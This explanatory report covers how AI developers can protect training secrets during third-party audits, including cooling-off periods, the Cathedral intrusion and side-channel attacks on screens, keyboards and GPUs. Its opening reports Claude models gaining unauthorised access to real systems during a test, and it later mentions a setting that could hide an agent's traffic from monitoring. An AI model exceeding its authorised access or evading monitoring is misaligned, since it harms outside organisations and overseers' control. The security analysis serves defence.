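Joint responsibility can fail through a misunderstanding. In a 2026 cybersecurity test, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulated environment with no internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the test environments online, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise, gaining unauthorised access to those of three organisations.

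Anthropic says the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. OpenAI has also reported models reaching the public internet during outside evaluations, including one run by the UK AI Security Institute. The reports describe models acting outside their tests, not leaks of training secrets. But a similar misunderstanding over an auditor's login could leave an account open because each side expects the other to close it. For every joint control, the contract should name the person responsible for carrying it out and the person who checks that it was done.

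### The AEF-1 standard

Developers and auditors usually negotiate these terms from scratch. Brundage and colleagues note that the contracts are rarely public. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has begun to set common terms in a standard called AEF-1. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the standard's full title as "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" and dates its first version to 4 December 2025.

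SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, has explained how it follows the standard. It lets developers see a report before publication and point out confidential business information. It withholds protected intellectual property and dangerous biological details, but does not let developers remove results for being unfavourable.

All of SecureBio's examples under "protecting sensitive information" concern published reports. The examples don't cover login keys, storage or breach notification, so this account of AEF-1 isn't evidence that the auditor's computers are secure. METR's description is much more useful for judging that.

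SecureBio also has its own secrets to protect. It keeps one set of test questions private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other questions. It puts unique marker text, called "canary strings", in its tests so that it can search for leaked copies. It gives developers only summary scores, which makes it harder to train a model on particular questions. A theft from SecureBio could spoil these tests for every developer.

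### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, a cybersecurity startup called Cathedral showed how an intruder can get into an AI developer through third-party software. Cathedral was taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find security flaws, and no auditor was involved. According to Inc. Russia's summary of reporting by The Washington Post, its researchers first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to the outside software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration.

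Cathedral's AI agents found flaws in that software and used them to enter Anthropic's systems in less than 12 hours. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about the company's most advanced models.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, exposing contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone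 else had used the flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security risk and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. It argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. Both companies have a commercial interest in defending their own accounts, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government and Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post, called them significant and said Anthropic could have done much better.

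Anthropic's assurance about weights is only partly comforting, because a training secret can be short enough to fit in a Slack message. The accounts do not mention Cathedral finding any training secrets.

Infobae argues that each AI company has one part that builds models behind strong defences and another that pays salaries and schedules meetings with the same software as any other business. An audit organisation may be almost entirely like the second part. Its secrets pass through ordinary email, calendars and chat, so it should keep a list of every outside program that can read them and disconnect those it doesn't need.

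METR's automated system escalates alerts that remain unresolved for 12 hours or more. Staff may well respond sooner, but Cathedral's agents needed less than 12 hours to get in. An auditor holding unreleased models should have software that can suspend a suspicious account immediately, before staff investigate.

An auditor's login to a developer's network is another outside connection. Someone who steals a login that opens only the system under test still has to break through another barrier to reach the rest of the company, but may not have to if the login also opens the staff chat.

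### Dividing secrets among auditors

A developer can limit what any one auditor could leak by showing each one only part of the material. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing some information with only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

METR silos information by evaluation. Researchers testing one company's model rarely need a rival's transcripts, so this rarely hinders their work. But it makes comparison harder, because someone who had seen how three companies monitor their AI agents would recognise a weak system at a fourth more quickly. METR reduces this problem by sharing its own methods, test tasks and infrastructure more widely among its staff.

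Dividing a single developer's secrets among auditors weakens an audit much more. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company and wrongly treats it as enough to judge the whole. The flaw METR found at Anthropic, where changing one setting could hide an agent's traffic from monitoring, is easy to miss in this way. If one auditor could read only the monitoring code and another only the agents' settings, both might honestly report finding nothing wrong.

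The gaps grow quickly with the number of compartments. An audit of six compartments has 15 pairs that might interact badly.

- Three auditors who see two compartments each can examine only three of the 15 pairs. One auditor knows each secret.
- Six auditors who see three compartments each can examine all 15 pairs, if the developer assigns them carefully. Three auditors then know each secret.
- One auditor who sees everything can examine all 15 pairs, but could leak all six secrets.

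The middle option still misses problems that involve three compartments, unless one auditor sees all three. It also needs six people with the right skills, whereas METR sent one person to Anthropic and three researchers investigated the incident at OpenAI.

A small team could instead appoint a lead who reads everyone's findings but not the underlying secrets. In the monitoring example, one auditor would report that the system relies on a particular setting, and the other would report that agents can change it. The lead could connect the two findings without reading any code. This works only if both auditors think their detail is worth reporting, so the lead should be able to ask them follow-up questions. If the answers don't fit together, the lead should also be able to see the original material.

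## Cooling-off periods and other duties on people

However a developer divides its secrets among auditors, each auditor will remember some of what they learned. The developer can only ask them to keep this information confidential and to stay out of certain jobs for a while. This wait is called a cooling-off period, and the term covers two protections with different aims.

### Independence and secrecy

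Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods mainly to protect auditors' independence. The waiting time would apply to people who move between an audit organisation and a company it audits, in either direction. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year may go easy on it, and one who worked there last year may end up judging their own decisions. Brundage and colleagues ask for cooling-off periods from AAL-2 upwards, and only for standard disclosure of conflicts of interest at AAL-1.

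Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same term for a measure that protects secrets. At ISL5, staff who transfer from one of the most sensitive compartments to another may have to wait before starting in the new one. For people who leave to join a competitor, RAND's scale relies on confidentiality agreements and exit procedures and sets no waiting time.

A contract needs separate cooling-off clauses to protect the auditor's independence and the developer's secrets, because a rule written for one purpose can fail to serve the other. An independence rule would stop someone who had just audited Anthropic from taking a job there, but would let them join OpenAI immediately. A secrecy rule would block the move to OpenAI but allow the job at Anthropic, since Anthropic loses no secrets by hiring its own auditor.

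Whoever writes a secrecy rule must also decide whether it forbids auditing a competitor. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who share an auditor may worry about information leaking from one to another. But if an audit takes three months, an auditor with no restrictions can do four a year, while one who has to wait 12 months before auditing a competitor can do one every 15 months, or 80% fewer. With so few frontier developers, it makes more sense to restrict jobs at rival developers, allow audits of them, and rely on silos inside the audit organisation to keep clients' secrets apart.

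### Waiting times in other professions

| Setting | Purpose | Restriction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of US listed companies | Independence | An audit firm loses a client whose chief executive or top finance officers recently worked on that client's audit for the firm | One year before the audit starts |
| Audits of EU listed companies, banks and insurers | Independence | A key audit partner may not take a senior management post at the client | Two years |
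| Lead audit partners, US | Independence | The partner must leave a client after five years | Five years away |
| Key audit partners, EU | Independence | The partner must leave a client after seven years | Three years away |
| US patent cases | Secrecy | People who saw an opponent's confidential technology may not help write patents in that field | Two years after the case ends, in a common template |
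| Mergers between competitors | Secrecy | People who saw the other side's sensitive data stay out of competing commercial roles if the deal fails | Set by contract, often six months to two years |

The one-year American rule comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron accounting scandal. It lets people take the job, but if a company hires a member of its audit team as finance chief too soon, the audit firm has to give up the client. AI audits could copy this rule to protect auditors' independence, but it would not protect secrets, because the developer whose secrets are at risk has no power over a rival that hires one of its auditors.

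Evidence that these rules work is limited. Brundage and colleagues say the rules help reduce bias from familiarity and self-interest. Accounting research on the danger of companies hiring from their auditors is mixed. In 2004, Menon and Williams found that companies with former audit partners among their officers or directors reported more unusual accounting adjustments, but in 2005, Geiger, North and O'Connell found no such pattern among companies that hired finance staff from their auditors. Neither study shows how long a cooling-off period should be.

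**Prosecution bars.** In a patent case, one company's lawyers read the other's confidential technical documents. If those lawyers also write patent applications for their client, they could word one to cover the opponent's unreleased product, perhaps without realising where the idea came from. A prosecution bar keeps them out of patent work in that field but lets them continue with the lawsuit and most of their other work. The Northern District of California's template order includes an optional bar. In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that whoever wants a bar must show that its length, scope and subject reasonably reflect the risk.

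A similar rule for AI auditors might let someone join a rival but bar them from certain work, such as filtering training data, for a year. This would restrict auditors much less than banning them from the job, but it would be harder to enforce. Outsiders can see lawyers' names on patent filings, but they rarely know who designed a rival's training run.

**Clean teams.** Two competitors planning a merger need to know each other's prices and costs, but antitrust law limits what they may share before the deal closes. They give the sensitive data to a clean team of outside advisers, or of employees with no part in setting prices or selling competing products. The team passes on only summaries. Brundage and colleagues mention clean teams as a model for AI audits. If a deal fails, a large company can usually find its clean-team members other work until the restriction on their work ends. A small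 audit organisation has fewer other roles to offer, though it could ask restricted staff to build testing tools for a while.

Nobody seems to have measured whether secrecy bars work. This would be hard to measure because there is nothing to observe when a bar succeeds, and an idea that someone carries away in memory leaves few traces.

### How long a training secret lasts

A developer can estimate how long a secrecy bar should last from how quickly rivals would catch up without the secret. Suppose a secret cuts the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of k, and ordinary progress halves the computing power that rivals need every h months. After h months a rival has gained a factor of 2, after 2h months a factor of 4, and after t months a factor of 2^(t/h). It has matched the secret when 2^(t/h) = k, which gives

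t = h × log₂(k).

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2012–2023 data in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months. At that rate, a twelve-month bar gives general progress enough time to match a secret that cuts compute by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. If the halving time were four months, the same bar would cover a factor of 2³ = 8. Faster progress makes secrets outdated sooner, so the bar can be shorter.

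Several estimates put the halving time close to eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, gives three estimates, equivalent to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a yearly gain of about 3.5 times, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Other estimates are much faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a main result of 6 times a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and gives its own best guess as 10 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate.

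The table converts these figures into halving times, and then into how long a bar would need to last for a secret that cuts computing needs by a factor of 3 or 10.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Halving time | Bar for a factor of 3 | Bar for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 2.8× | 8 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 11 months | 22 months |
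| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 4.6 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 3.6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60× | 2 months | 3 months | 7 months |

Epoch AI's 80% interval around its best guess runs from 2 to 50 times a year, so the bar for a tenfold secret could be anywhere from 7 to 40 months. The estimates draw on few models, often with guessed training budgets, and don't fully capture progress made after the main training run. Some also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is a serious weakness here because the bar is meant to protect one developer's lead over another.

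The formula also assumes steady progress, but AI may speed progress up. METR (2026) considered a case in which Anthropic's researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and AI then multiplied their code output by eight. Under one standard economic model, they would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. If the whole field's progress sped up as much, a halving time of eight months would shrink to less than three months. The real effect would probably be smaller, since researchers also need computing power for experiments, and METR warns that new code may not be equivalent to old code.

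Another difficulty is that k can depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may come from larger computing budgets increasing the benefit of a few existing methods, rather than from a stream of new ones. In Epoch AI's experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older design at a training budget of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. With an eight-month halving time, those factors call for bars of 21 and 38 months. A developer should therefore estimate k at the scale of its rivals' next models, not from a small test. The experiments were tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for the largest models.

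The formula assumes that the rival has the engineers, data and computing power to use the secret, and that nobody discovers it independently. If a rival does, or someone publishes the same method, the restriction has no further purpose and should end early.

The formula could make the bar too short because it assumes that later progress replaces the secret, while the gains from some methods combine. If a rival has become three times as efficient by ordinary means when the bar ends, learning a secret worth another factor of three may make it nine times as efficient, so the secret would have lost none of its value. The formula is therefore better suited to a method that newer ones will replace than to a trick that improves almost any training run.

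Even so, the calculation can help show when a bar is out of proportion. Suppose an auditor saw a data-filtering method that cuts computing needs by a factor of 1.25 and an architecture change that cuts them by a factor of 3. With a halving time of eight months, the first justifies a bar of under three months and the second a bar of about 13. An auditor who saw only the filtering method should not get the 13-month bar. The bar should run from the day the auditor last saw the secret. In a continuous AAL-3 audit, the auditor keeps seeing the secret, so the bar starts only when the auditor leaves.

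Other secrets don't follow this formula. A launch date loses most of its value on launch day, and details of a security flaw lose most of theirs once the developer fixes it.

### Confidentiality agreements, vetting and penalties

A non-disclosure agreement lets an auditor take any job but forbids them to reveal or use what they learned. Because it restricts them much less than a bar on jobs, it can last longer, perhaps until the secret becomes public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend agreements that explicitly cover training secrets, starting at ISL1, alongside technical controls. At ISL3, people sign a separate agreement for each compartment, identified by its codeword.

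An auditor's contract must allow the auditor to report wrongdoing. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The contract should say this plainly, or the auditor may be too worried about a lawsuit to report a serious danger.

Vetting is meant to identify risky people before they see anything. RAND's scale adds background screening at ISL3. At ISL4, staff with access to the most sensitive secrets must report relationships that could lead to conflicts or coercion, and need approval for some foreign travel. People in powerful roles must take holidays, so that a colleague covers their work and may notice misuse. ISL5 calls for security clearance or an equivalent, and may require people to live on or beside the site.

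Screening auditors before they see material at the same level would be reasonable, but the developer shouldn't do it. A company that knows about an auditor's debts, relationships and travel could use that information to pressure them, and it could cite a vague security concern to reject a critic. An accreditation body or a government agency could do the checks and tell the developer only whether the auditor passed.

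Nationality is harder to deal with. ISL5 would restrict some secrets to people cleared by a single country, such as the United States. Brundage and colleagues expect that an AAL-4 audit might need auditors from several countries, because it could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. If it did, a developer could not fully comply with both. Even at much lower levels of assurance, export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some material.

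Liability makes the auditor or their employer pay for a breach, but only up to what they can afford. In one of RAND's scenarios, a training recipe is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing power, far more than a small non-profit could pay. Insurance might cover part of the loss. Unlimited liability would mainly drive small auditors out of the field, because even honest ones could not accept the risk.

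Professional sanctions don't depend on how much money the auditor has. Casper and colleagues point to financial audit, where confidentiality training, contracts, common standards and regulators help hold people to account. An accountant who leaks a client's secrets can lose the right to practise. Most AI auditors have no licence to lose, though the accreditation scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose would change that.

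### Is an auditor a greater risk than an employee?

Casper and colleagues argue that enforcement like that used in financial auditing could reduce the risk of an auditor leaking information to roughly that of an employee doing so. They add that employees may pose the greater risk, because developers regularly hire researchers from each other.

This argument, like the one Charnock and colleagues make about embedded evaluators, is most convincing for a short, narrow assignment. A researcher who has spent two years improving a training method knows which experiments failed and how to get the code working. An auditor who spent three weeks testing a monitoring system knows much less that would help a competitor build a model.

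But auditors add to the risk from employees, and how much they add depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows it has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year.

- If 200 employees know it, the chance of at least one leak is 86.6%. Three auditors raise it to 87.0%.
- If five employees know it, the chance is 4.9%. Three auditors raise it to 7.7%.

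Auditors barely change the risk in the first case, but in the second they increase it by more than half. Even if auditors are just as trustworthy as employees, it can therefore be unwise to share the most closely held secrets with them.

Auditors also have different incentives from employees. An employee with shares in the company loses money if a leak helps a rival. Brundage and colleagues say that lead auditors should hold no direct stake in a company they audit. This is a sensible way to keep auditors independent, but it removes one reason to be discreet. The need to protect their reputation may make up for this, since an audit organisation known for leaks would struggle to find clients.

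Casper and colleagues admit it is unclear whether developers could get auditors to follow the rules as reliably as employees do without outside legal structures. For broad audits, their comparison of auditors to employees describes what a well-regulated profession might achieve, but it is not yet safe to assume it holds for today's auditors.

### Former auditors and friendly questions

RAND's experts thought even amateurs could get training secrets out of former employees. Some former staff take files with them or sell what they know. Others talk without realising that a routine detail of their old job was confidential. Former auditors could easily do the same, especially if they have audited several companies and no longer remember which details came from a published paper.

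Someone using elicitation exploits this by starting an apparently innocent conversation and steering it towards the secret without revealing why they want to know. At a conference dinner, for instance, they might remark that no serious developer still uses a certain training method. An auditor who knows this is false may correct them out of professional pride, without realising that they have disclosed something valuable.

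Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see AI researchers as good targets because their culture rewards openness and their conferences offer many chances to talk. They recommend training staff to expect to be approached. At ISL2, they add exit procedures that include reminding people of their continuing duties.

An auditor's exit meeting should also cover which topics remain confidential and when each restriction ends. "Everything you saw" is too vague to help an auditor decide what they can say in a casual conversation two years later. The parties could write the list of topics in general terms and keep it at the developer's premises, since it would show a thief what to look for. The auditor should have someone to call when they aren't sure what they may say, preferably at the audit organisation, so that the developer doesn't learn about every conversation.

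### California, and the problem of proof

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are based, makes most non-compete terms void. In one of the leading cases, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had made a tax manager, Raymond Edwards, agree not to do similar work for certain clients for 18 months after he left. The California Supreme Court held in 2008 that this term was invalid. Since 2024, state law has also made such terms unenforceable regardless of where and when the person signed them.

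A developer therefore probably cannot stop an individual auditor in California from joining a rival. It has more freedom to restrict the audit organisation by contract, because the same court held in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that judges should assess whether restraints between businesses are reasonable. For example, the organisation could promise not to build competing models, but this would not bind a person who resigns. Developers might also break antitrust law if they agreed not to hire each other's auditors.

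Other places are more willing to restrict where people work next. English courts will enforce a non-compete term if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, which matters for auditors based in London. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a US federal appeals court applying Illinois law upheld an order that kept a manager from starting a job at a rival for several months, because he would inevitably have relied on PepsiCo's secrets there. California's courts reject that argument. The US federal trade-secrets law also does not let a judge block someone from taking a job merely because of what they know.

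Confidentiality agreements remain enforceable in California, but the developer has to show that someone broke one. Showing a breach is easier with files, because an upload leaves a dated record. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a 2025 indictment of a man accused of uploading a large American technology company's proprietary information before he left it to start another company.

To prove that an auditor carried an idea to a rival, a developer would usually have to show that the auditor saw the idea, that the rival later used something very similar, and that the rival didn't work it out independently. The developer may never see the rival's methods unless a court orders their disclosure. Trade-secret law allows independent discovery, and in a fast-moving field several teams often have similar ideas at about the same time.

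Good records would make these disputes fairer. The developer could log which secrets each auditor saw and deposit a dated, encrypted description of each secret with a neutral party. A rival that hires a former auditor could record what they worked on and keep them away from the projects most closely related to the audit. These records could also protect honest auditors from a developer that might use a weak accusation to punish them for a critical report.

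### Too few people, and a wage to pay

Few people have the skills to audit a frontier developer, and many of them have worked for one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a long cooling-off period could be prohibitive. Strict rules on financial ties cause a similar shortage. Many experts own shares in AI companies and cannot easily sell them while the companies remain private. Financial audit often treats dependence on one client as worrying once that client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but an AI auditor with only a few possible clients could hardly stay below that level.

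A cooling-off period also makes audit work less attractive, especially to people with the most other job options. A talented researcher might accept an auditor's lower salary for two years, but not if the job then kept them from better-paid work for another year.

A secrecy bar is fair only if someone pays the auditor while it lasts. Suppose three auditors each earn $250,000 a year and all want to join a rival developer after the same audit. Paying them for twelve months would cost $750,000, more than the upper estimate of $600,000 for an entire AAL-1 audit. If the developer pays, the auditors will depend for a year on the company they have just judged, which undermines their independence and might make them hesitate to criticise it until the last payment arrives.

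It would be better for all developers to pay into a common fund and for an outside body to decide who receives the money. This would remove the temptation to pay lenient auditors more than critical ones. In California the cooling-off period would probably have to be voluntary, because an auditor could resign and take the new job without waiting.

### Alternatives to waiting

Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently left a developer could work on an audit as subcontractors with a very specific technical task, while someone else leads the audit. For example, a former engineer could explain how the developer's training logs work, and an independent lead auditor could decide whether the logs support the developer's claims. Anyone who works on the audit should disclose any shares they hold in the developer.

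This proposal is meant to protect independence, but a narrow task also limits how many new secrets the subcontractor learns. An engineer who came from a rival and plans to go back is a much greater danger than one who recently left the audited company and already knows many of its secrets. A narrow task isn't enough for the engineer from a rival, so the developer should also choose material that would be of little use to that rival.

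The subcontractor could do all the real work while the lead auditor contributes only their name. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which research has linked to better results in financial audits.

Governments could also do the most sensitive audit work themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine auditing systems in high-risk industries and found that public bodies tended to be more involved where the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain and the possible harm was great. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, gather the evidence and judge it. For some radio equipment, private auditors do most of the work and officials oversee them.

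Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests of AI models. They would leave black-box tests and audits of governance and security largely to private firms under public oversight. Officials can face stronger penalties than a private contract provides. In the United States, for instance, it is a crime for a federal employee to disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets learned on the job.

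The study does not measure whether the systems it compares are effective, so it is better evidence of how governments divide the work than of how they should divide it. Its division of work is also less suitable when secrecy is the main concern, because a security audit can reveal exactly where a developer's defences are weak. A large country might also need hundreds of public auditors. Governments would have to recruit them from the same small pool, usually for lower pay, and AI companies could later hire them away.

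A developer with a particularly valuable secret can often avoid most of the waiting by showing it to a single auditor, who checks a summary of it for the rest of the team. Only that auditor would then need a secrecy bar, and the common fund would pay for it.

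## Signals given off by equipment

Even if only one auditor is allowed to see a secret, equipment in the room can leak it. Screens, keyboards, processors and network connections produce unintended signals, called side channels, that someone nearby can sometimes use to find out what an auditor is reading or typing, or what kind of model is running. TEMPEST is the government name for studying revealing emanations and protecting against them.

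Brass-Gershovich and colleagues trace these attacks to the Second World War and say they have become much cheaper since. They consider the attacks impractical for stealing a full set of weights, because of its size, but more feasible for stealing training secrets and the keys that protect them.

### How a signal gives data away

Each leak has a source, a path, a receiver and a reconstruction. When a monitor displays text, the source is the video cable, because a changing current in a wire emits electromagnetic waves. The path runs through the air and perhaps a wall. The receiver is an antenna connected to a radio, and software reconstructs the picture from the recording. A defender can stop the leak by breaking any one of these four parts.

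| Signal | Source | Path | Receiver | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | Changing currents in cables, chips and memory | Air and walls | Antenna and radio | Text on a screen, a model's structure |
| Power use | A chip that draws more current for some calculations than others | Supply wiring | Sensor on the wiring | Which operations the chip performs |
| Sound | Keys that each sound slightly different | Air, or a video call | Microphone | Typed text |
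| Traffic pattern | Encrypted packets that keep their size and timing | The network | Any point the packets pass through | The topic of a chat, the model in use |

In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so an antenna six metres away receives 1/36 of the power it would receive at one metre. Metal shielding blocks almost all of the signal. Noise from other equipment makes the signal harder to reconstruct, but an attacker can cut random noise by a factor of √n by averaging n recordings of the same signal. A monitor typically redraws its picture 60 times a second, so a page left open for one minute gives the attacker 3,600 copies, enough to cut the noise by a factor of 60.

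### What an auditor reads

In 1985, the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units: An Eavesdropping Risk?*, the first public account of reading a screen from the signals it gives off. He reported that, from several hundred metres away, an ordinary television set, a directional antenna and an amplifier could pick up the picture on the cathode-ray computer displays of the time.

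Modern digital screens are harder to read from the signals they give off. An HDMI cable carries each signal on a pair of wires with opposite voltages, so the radiation from the two wires mostly cancels out. A weak signal still escapes because the wires never match perfectly. HDMI also encodes each eight-bit colour value as ten bits, which scrambles the relation between the signal and the picture's brightness.

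Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-TEMPEST*, trained a neural network to undo this scrambling. They used a laptop, an off-the-shelf radio receiver, an antenna and an amplifier. They then ran text-recognition software on the recovered pictures and measured the share of characters it got wrong. The error rate was 92% with an earlier open-source tool and 35% with their network trained on real recordings. It fell to 30% when they trained the network on simulated signals before the real recordings.

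Fernández and colleagues expect a human reader to fill in most of the missing text from context. That would work for a memo but less well for a table of training settings, because a reader can rarely infer a missing digit from context. If 30% of characters are wrong and the errors are independent, a four-digit number comes out right only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Uncommon symbols such as τ and π also came out badly, while larger text was easier to recover.

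The researchers placed their antenna close to the cable. They describe an attacker working from the other side of a wall but did not test this. The network was also sensitive to the screen's settings, and it got half of the characters wrong in one example at a different resolution. A determined attacker could train a separate version for each common resolution. After training on simulated signals, the network needed only about 90 real recordings to match the 35% error rate.

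Standard equipment makes this preparation easier. *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter–Ballot Linking* (2026), a study of Brazil's electronic polling system, explains that an attacker who can estimate a display's pixel rate has far fewer frequencies to search. A developer that gives every auditor the same monitor at the same resolution makes its pixel rate easy to estimate.

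An attacker can also read a phone's screen from the signals it gives off, without seeing the screen. Zhuoran Liu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 and called it "screen gleaning". Phones radiate much less than monitors, and the recovered images were almost unreadable to a person. But the researchers' software only had to decide which of ten digits each image showed, which is enough to steal a login code. The hardware login keys that METR uses avoid this risk because they don't display a code.

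These results matter most for auditors who work outside the developer's premises. A remote desktop keeps files on the developer's server, but the picture still reaches the auditor's screen. If the auditor plugs a laptop into a monitor in a hotel room, an attacker could rent the room next door to try to pick up the signals. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow remote work only from approved fixed locations, which would rule out hotels.

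### What an auditor types

Keys sound different partly because they sit at different places on the keyboard. Researchers have studied how to identify keystrokes from these sounds since at least 2004. In 2023, Joshua Harrison, Ehsan Toreini and Maryam Mehrnezhad trained a neural network on recordings of a laptop's keys and tested it on the same laptop. It identified 95% of keystrokes recorded by a phone 17 centimetres away, and 93% of those recorded over a Zoom call. These figures therefore apply to an attacker who has already collected labelled samples from the target's keyboard.

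Researchers have tried to remove that condition. *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text* (2026) describes a self-supervised attack, which learns largely without labelled examples. *DECKER* (2026) aims to recognise keys across different keyboards, and lists laptops, phones, earbuds and conference equipment as possible microphones. Language models also help, because they can correct a misheard letter from the words around it.

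This correction works best on ordinary prose. *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2026) cites earlier work by Halevi and Saxena, who found that random passwords and touch-typing both made recovery harder. An auditor's interview notes are therefore easier to recover than a randomly generated password.

A ban on phones removes the most convenient microphone from an audit room, but it doesn't cover a video interview in which the auditor types notes on the laptop used for the call. The simplest precautions are to mute the microphone while typing or to have a colleague who is not on the call take notes by hand.

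The timing of network traffic can also leak information about what someone types. SSH, an encrypted system for controlling a distant computer, could send each keystroke as a separate packet. Song, Wagner and Tian studied the gaps between these keystrokes, whose length gives some information about which two keys the user pressed. A remote desktop may have the same weakness if it sends keystrokes one at a time.

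### What a processor reveals about a model

A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it handles. Changing a stored value from 0000 to 1111 flips four bits, while changing it to 0001 flips one, and each flip takes energy. If researchers know a model's inputs, they can calculate how many bits would flip for each possible value of a weight and see which value best matches their power measurements over many runs.

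Researchers have used this and related methods on progressively larger hardware. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) showed that the signal from a magnetic sensor follows the steps of a network running on a GPU. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered individual weights from small NVIDIA boards of the kind used in cameras and drones. In *TPUXtract* (2024), Ashley Kurian and colleagues recovered the layer settings of models running on Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip. Two studies from 2026 measured larger graphics cards from a distance. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues looked for weights. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues used an attack called ModelSpy to recover a model's architecture.

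| Attack | Hardware | Distance | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | NVIDIA Jetson Nano | Probe at the chip | 9,564 weights and other parameters, from two layers of an image model |
| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU | Probe at the chip | Layer settings, with 99.9% accuracy |
| Kraken | NVIDIA RTX 4090 running a language model with about a billion weights | 1 metre, through glass | Traces of single weights, with the seven preceding weights already known |
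| ModelSpy | Five consumer NVIDIA cards | Up to 6 metres | Layer types with 97.6% accuracy and layer settings with 94.0%, averaged over the five cards |

To recover a model's weights, BarraCUDA required physical access to the board, ten days of recording and then about six minutes of computation for each weight. At that rate, a single machine would need about 11 million years to recover a trillion weights, and 10,000 machines would need more than 1,000 years. The researchers lacked the computing resources to recover all the weights of even the image model in their experiment, which has millions, though they thought a state or a well-funded company could do it.

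Kraken worked from further away but recovered much less. For each weight it targeted, the researchers already knew the previous seven, so they had to choose among only 5,106 possible values. They fed in 4,000 different inputs, recorded each 500 times, and ranked the possible values, with the correct one near the top. Horvath and colleagues say that this leakage is not yet practical to exploit. But they point out that an attacker who already has a public base model needs to recover only the weights that the developer changed, which can be a small share of the total with parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

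**Architecture.** The ModelSpy attack recovers the types and sizes of a model's layers, but not its weights. A GPU reads and writes memory differently from layer to layer, which changes the strength of the radio waves it gives off. The researchers hid the receiver in a backpack. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* describes how someone could carry such a backpack down an office corridor and recover the structure of the model running on that floor.

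In tests on one card, accuracy in identifying layers was about 87% at five metres but fell to 42% at seven. The received power only about halves between those distances, so once the signal is close to the noise, a little more distance can greatly reduce accuracy. Ordinary walls gave much less protection. Accuracy was 97.1% with a clear line of sight and about 96% through wood, concrete or glass. An early test with a dish antenna worked from more than ten metres away.

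The attack works best when the attacker has trained the software on the same card the developer uses. Average accuracy fell to 70.5% when the researchers trained it on one generation of cards and tested it on another. ModelSpy also performs poorly on unusual layers missing from its training data. This limits the threat to training secrets, because a developer's most valuable architectural secret may be such a layer.

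A processor's signals may also reveal the text it handles. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) investigates whether electromagnetic measurements can recover the prompts and outputs of language models on small devices. It focuses on the last step of the calculation, where the model scores each possible next word. In an audit, the prompts could include the auditor's private test questions.

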